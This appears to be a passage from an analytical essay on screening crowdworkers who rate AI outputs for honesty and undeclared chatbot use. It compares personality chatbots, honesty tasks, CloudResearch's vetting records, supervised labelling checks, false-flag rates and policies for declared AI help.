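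Dukanovic and Krpan matched 33 candidates with 33 of the others on age, gender, education and job level. On the questionnaire's five-point scale, the candidates scored roughly half a point higher on every trait except neuroticism. The chatbot's scores showed no significant difference between the two groups on any trait. They conclude that the chatbot is less susceptible to social desirability.

That conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. A comparison of two groups of 33 would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. The candidates had also heard that a consultant would write reports based on the psychometric tests, so they may have seen less reason to impress the chatbot.

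The chatbot's scores were also weak measures of some traits. They correlated with the questionnaire at about .45 for conscientiousness and extraversion, but at only .26 for agreeableness and .09 for neuroticism, the two lowest of the five traits. A score that barely reflects a trait may not rise when people exaggerate that trait. The weak result for agreeableness matters to a firm looking for kind or honest raters, because agreeableness is the closest of the five to what it wants.

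The "lower predictive validity" in the paper's title refers to predicting education and current job level, not later job performance. The chatbot's scores predicted neither education nor job level. The questionnaire's conscientiousness score predicted education, but none of its scores significantly predicted job level. The questionnaire's advantage is therefore small, and an employer could learn a candidate's education from a CV.

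The bank's candidates took the assessment during a video meeting the bank hosted. But a crowdworker alone at home could paste the chatbot's questions into another chatbot, and one model would be scoring another model's answers. Having to type answers may also put people off, since 264 people responded to the survey but only 159 finished the chatbot interview.

Applicants may change what they say when they know a machine is judging them. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2026) reports on research with more than 13,000 participants, in which candidates who believed an algorithm was assessing them stressed their analytical strengths and played down their empathy. A firm that used a chatbot to look for altruistic raters might therefore make them harder to identify.

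### Asking people who know the worker

Acquaintances can describe how someone behaves over years. In Ashton and Lee's research, their ratings of students' honesty-humility agreed moderately well with the students' own ratings. Dukanovic and Krpan describe an earlier study of undergraduates in which adding a chatbot's personality scores to questionnaires better predicted how well peers thought the students had adjusted to college. In both studies, the people describing the students had nothing to gain from flattering them.

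An applicant's friend has a reason to flatter, and can paste the form into a chatbot as easily as the applicant can. A firm that recruits online would also struggle to check that the friend exists. The requirement would be hardest on people who have recently moved to a new country or have only worked alone from home.

A team leader who has seen a rater's work is a better source of information, and can report again every few months. But team leaders mostly see finished labels, so they may know that a rater is punctual and accurate without knowing whether the rater or a chatbot chose the labels.

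### Giving workers a chance to lie

A behavioural honesty task measures what people do when they can earn more by lying. In the usual version, as in the die-roll experiments on AI and dishonesty, people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. This works well for groups, because honest reports should average 3.5, but it gives little information about one person. An honest worker has only about a 1.5% chance of rolling five or more sixes in ten rolls, so reporting that many is suspicious, but a liar who claims three sixes will look normal.

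An applicant has to decide for themselves whether to lie, so a chatbot can't simply take the test for them, but it could recognise the task and suggest a believable number of sixes to report. People may also behave better than usual if they suspect they are being tested. Because lying earns only a few cents, the result may not predict whether someone would cheat on a job they valued.

Other tasks let the firm check the claim. For example, it could offer a paid study to owners of a product that doesn't exist. CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit participants, says it has created tasks aimed at people who are willing to lie about their personal information. The firm deceives workers to some extent with these tasks, and a worker may reasonably resent being tempted to fail.

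Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, asked Mechanical Turk workers six factual questions about politics and government and told them not to search for the answers. Afterwards, 3.3% of workers CloudResearch had approved admitted searching, compared with 14.6% of a standard sample and 26.1% of workers it had blocked.

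The survey page also recorded that 18.3% of the approved workers left the window during those questions. Some may have been checking their email, but others probably looked up answers and didn't admit it. The study offered no bonus for correct answers, so it measured whether people follow an instruction more than whether they resist a financial incentive to cheat.

### A record across many tasks

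CloudResearch sorts workers by their conduct over time. By 2022, it had approved about 100,000 Mechanical Turk workers and blocked about 65,000, using three kinds of evidence:

- Researchers' exclusion lists. A researcher can bar a worker from future studies without rejecting the work, and CloudResearch notes who appears on several lists.
- Its own surveys. These test attention and comprehension with questions from a large library, so that workers don't see the same ones repeatedly.
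- Technical signs. These include a suspicious location, software that fills in rating grids automatically, and several attempts from one device.

The exclusion lists matter because researchers rarely reject submissions. Hauser and colleagues report that researchers using CloudResearch had rejected only 0.5% of 40 million submissions, and that 49% of these researchers had never rejected one. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected ratings only from Prolific workers with approval rates above 95%. Its researchers still removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, because they failed attention checks, rushed or failed other quality criteria.

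To test the vetting, Hauser and colleagues gave the same survey to about 300 workers from each group. Workers in the standard sample needed a 95% approval rate and 100 completed tasks.

| | Approved | Standard sample | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions right, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Would pay an implausible price for a soda | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
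| Reliability of extraversion scores | .89 | .83 | .69 |

The last row shows that blocked workers answered related statements less consistently, so their scores on a personality inventory used for screening would have been less trustworthy even without chatbots.

The differences are large, but the test is partly circular because CloudResearch had already used similar questions to sort the workers. Five of the six researchers worked for the company. *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality*, by Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues, compared Mechanical Turk samples from before and after the vetting began, but CloudResearch staff took part in that study too.

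Hauser and colleagues' paper also appeared a few weeks before ChatGPT. It is good evidence that a record can separate careful workers from careless ones, but it can't show that a record identifies chatbot users, who could pass every test in the table if they were careful.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a more recent study of 5,200 respondents, found a similar pattern across platforms. Panels that a company runs directly gave better human data than hybrid networks, which did better than marketplaces that combine many sources. This difference was several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot help. Direct panels also cost the least per good response. A company that runs its own panel can follow its workers over time, but such panels may also recruit or pay differently, and a Prolific researcher led the study.

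Records could also help a platform find the few workers behind most of the ChatGPT use that Sehgal and colleagues observed. The platform would have to examine the work itself, since assistance was unrelated to how many submissions a worker made per day. For ratings, it could add up each worker's peer prediction scores over thousands of labels.

### Checks that reach the labelling

A researcher in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues prefers a small in-house group of annotators whose responses get regular random checks. A labelling firm could similarly supervise a sample of each rater's ordinary work and compare it with the rater's unsupervised work.

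Suppose a rater agrees with a popular chatbot on 70 of 100 comparisons under supervision, and on 90 of 100 similar ones at home. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The check compares raters with themselves, so it doesn't penalise people who naturally agree with chatbots. It could still mislead if being watched makes a rater nervous, and it works only if the firm compares the answers with those of the chatbot the rater uses.

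The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it measures | Could a model still supply the answers? | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised questionnaire | How applicants describe themselves | Hardly, if the supervisor sees the screen, but it can coach them beforehand | Admission |
| Live interview | How applicants explain their conduct | Yes, by suggesting answers during the call | Admission |
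| Chatbot interview | Traits inferred from typed answers | Yes, unless someone supervises | Admission |
| Acquaintances' reports | Reputation | Yes, if the acquaintance uses one | Admission |
| Honesty task | Willingness to lie for a small gain | It can only give advice | Admission, unless the firm repeats it |
| Record across tasks | Past conduct | Yes, where nobody detected it | Both, if the firm keeps it up to date |
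| Supervised sample of labelling | The rater's judgments | Hardly, during the session | Later labelling |

### False flags and second languages

The more tests a worker takes, the greater the chance of a false accusation. If a platform used tests with the 2.4% false positive rate from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* in 20 studies, and the errors were independent, 38% of honest workers would fail at least once. If the platform acted only after three failures, it would wrongly accuse about 1.2% of honest workers. It would still catch 96% of dishonest workers if each test had a 30% chance of detecting them.

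The errors often won't be independent. Someone who drafts answers in a word processor, or moves text in and out of a translation tool, may fail a pasting test every time. Twenty flags for the same habit are hardly more evidence than one, and workers using a second language are the most likely to have that habit.

CloudResearch tests people's attention and English comprehension, and excludes those who seem "unable or unwilling" to follow instructions. A firm that needs labels for English text has good reason to require good English. But reading slowly doesn't make someone dishonest, and a firm that uses one list to screen for both English and honesty can't tell slow readers from dishonest applicants. To test character, the firm could offer the questions in the applicant's first language, as Dukanovic and Krpan did.

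Putting a worker on an exclusion list is gentler than rejecting their work, because they still get paid and keep their approval rate. But a worker who never learns about the exclusion can't challenge it. Rejections are more visible but do more harm to the worker, and either decision may be based on little more than writing style. A fair appeal requires telling the worker why they were flagged, giving them some way to prove their case, and having a person who can overturn the decision. A short, paid, supervised session would give an honest worker a chance to prove their case, and would be less intrusive than recording everyone's screen all day.

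### Allowing AI help that workers declare

Allowing harmless AI help can also reduce the number of people a firm has to catch. Of 120 researchers who answered a question from Velutharambath and colleagues about such help, 50.8% saw some situations where it might be partly acceptable, and 11.7% said it never was. The most popular exception was polishing grammar, and a few mentioned support for non-native speakers. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers who permit AI use to give concrete examples of what is allowed and forbidden, and to ask workers which tool they used, what they used it for, and how much they relied on it.

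They also advise restricting AI in studies of attitudes or personality. Preference ratings need the same restriction for the choice, but not for the explanation that follows. A labelling page could ask the rater to read both answers and choose one. It would then lock the choice before offering a model to help translate or tidy the explanation. If the firm supplied the model, it would have a record of the help without watching the rest of the rater's screen.

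This wouldn't stop a rater from consulting a chatbot on a phone before choosing, so the firm would still need to check some of the labelling. Not everyone will declare their use of AI, either. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which the instructions did not forbid, but it is unknown how many others used it without saying so.

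Workers will be more honest about using language models if they aren't penalized for declaring it. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, directly asking workers not to use the models discouraged admissions more than use, and workers will soon stop declaring help if a firm punishes them for it.

The firm could even let raters revise their answers after seeing a model's opinion, as long as it kept both versions. A trainer like Carol could then have openly used a model to check her work, and the developer would still have had her first judgment.
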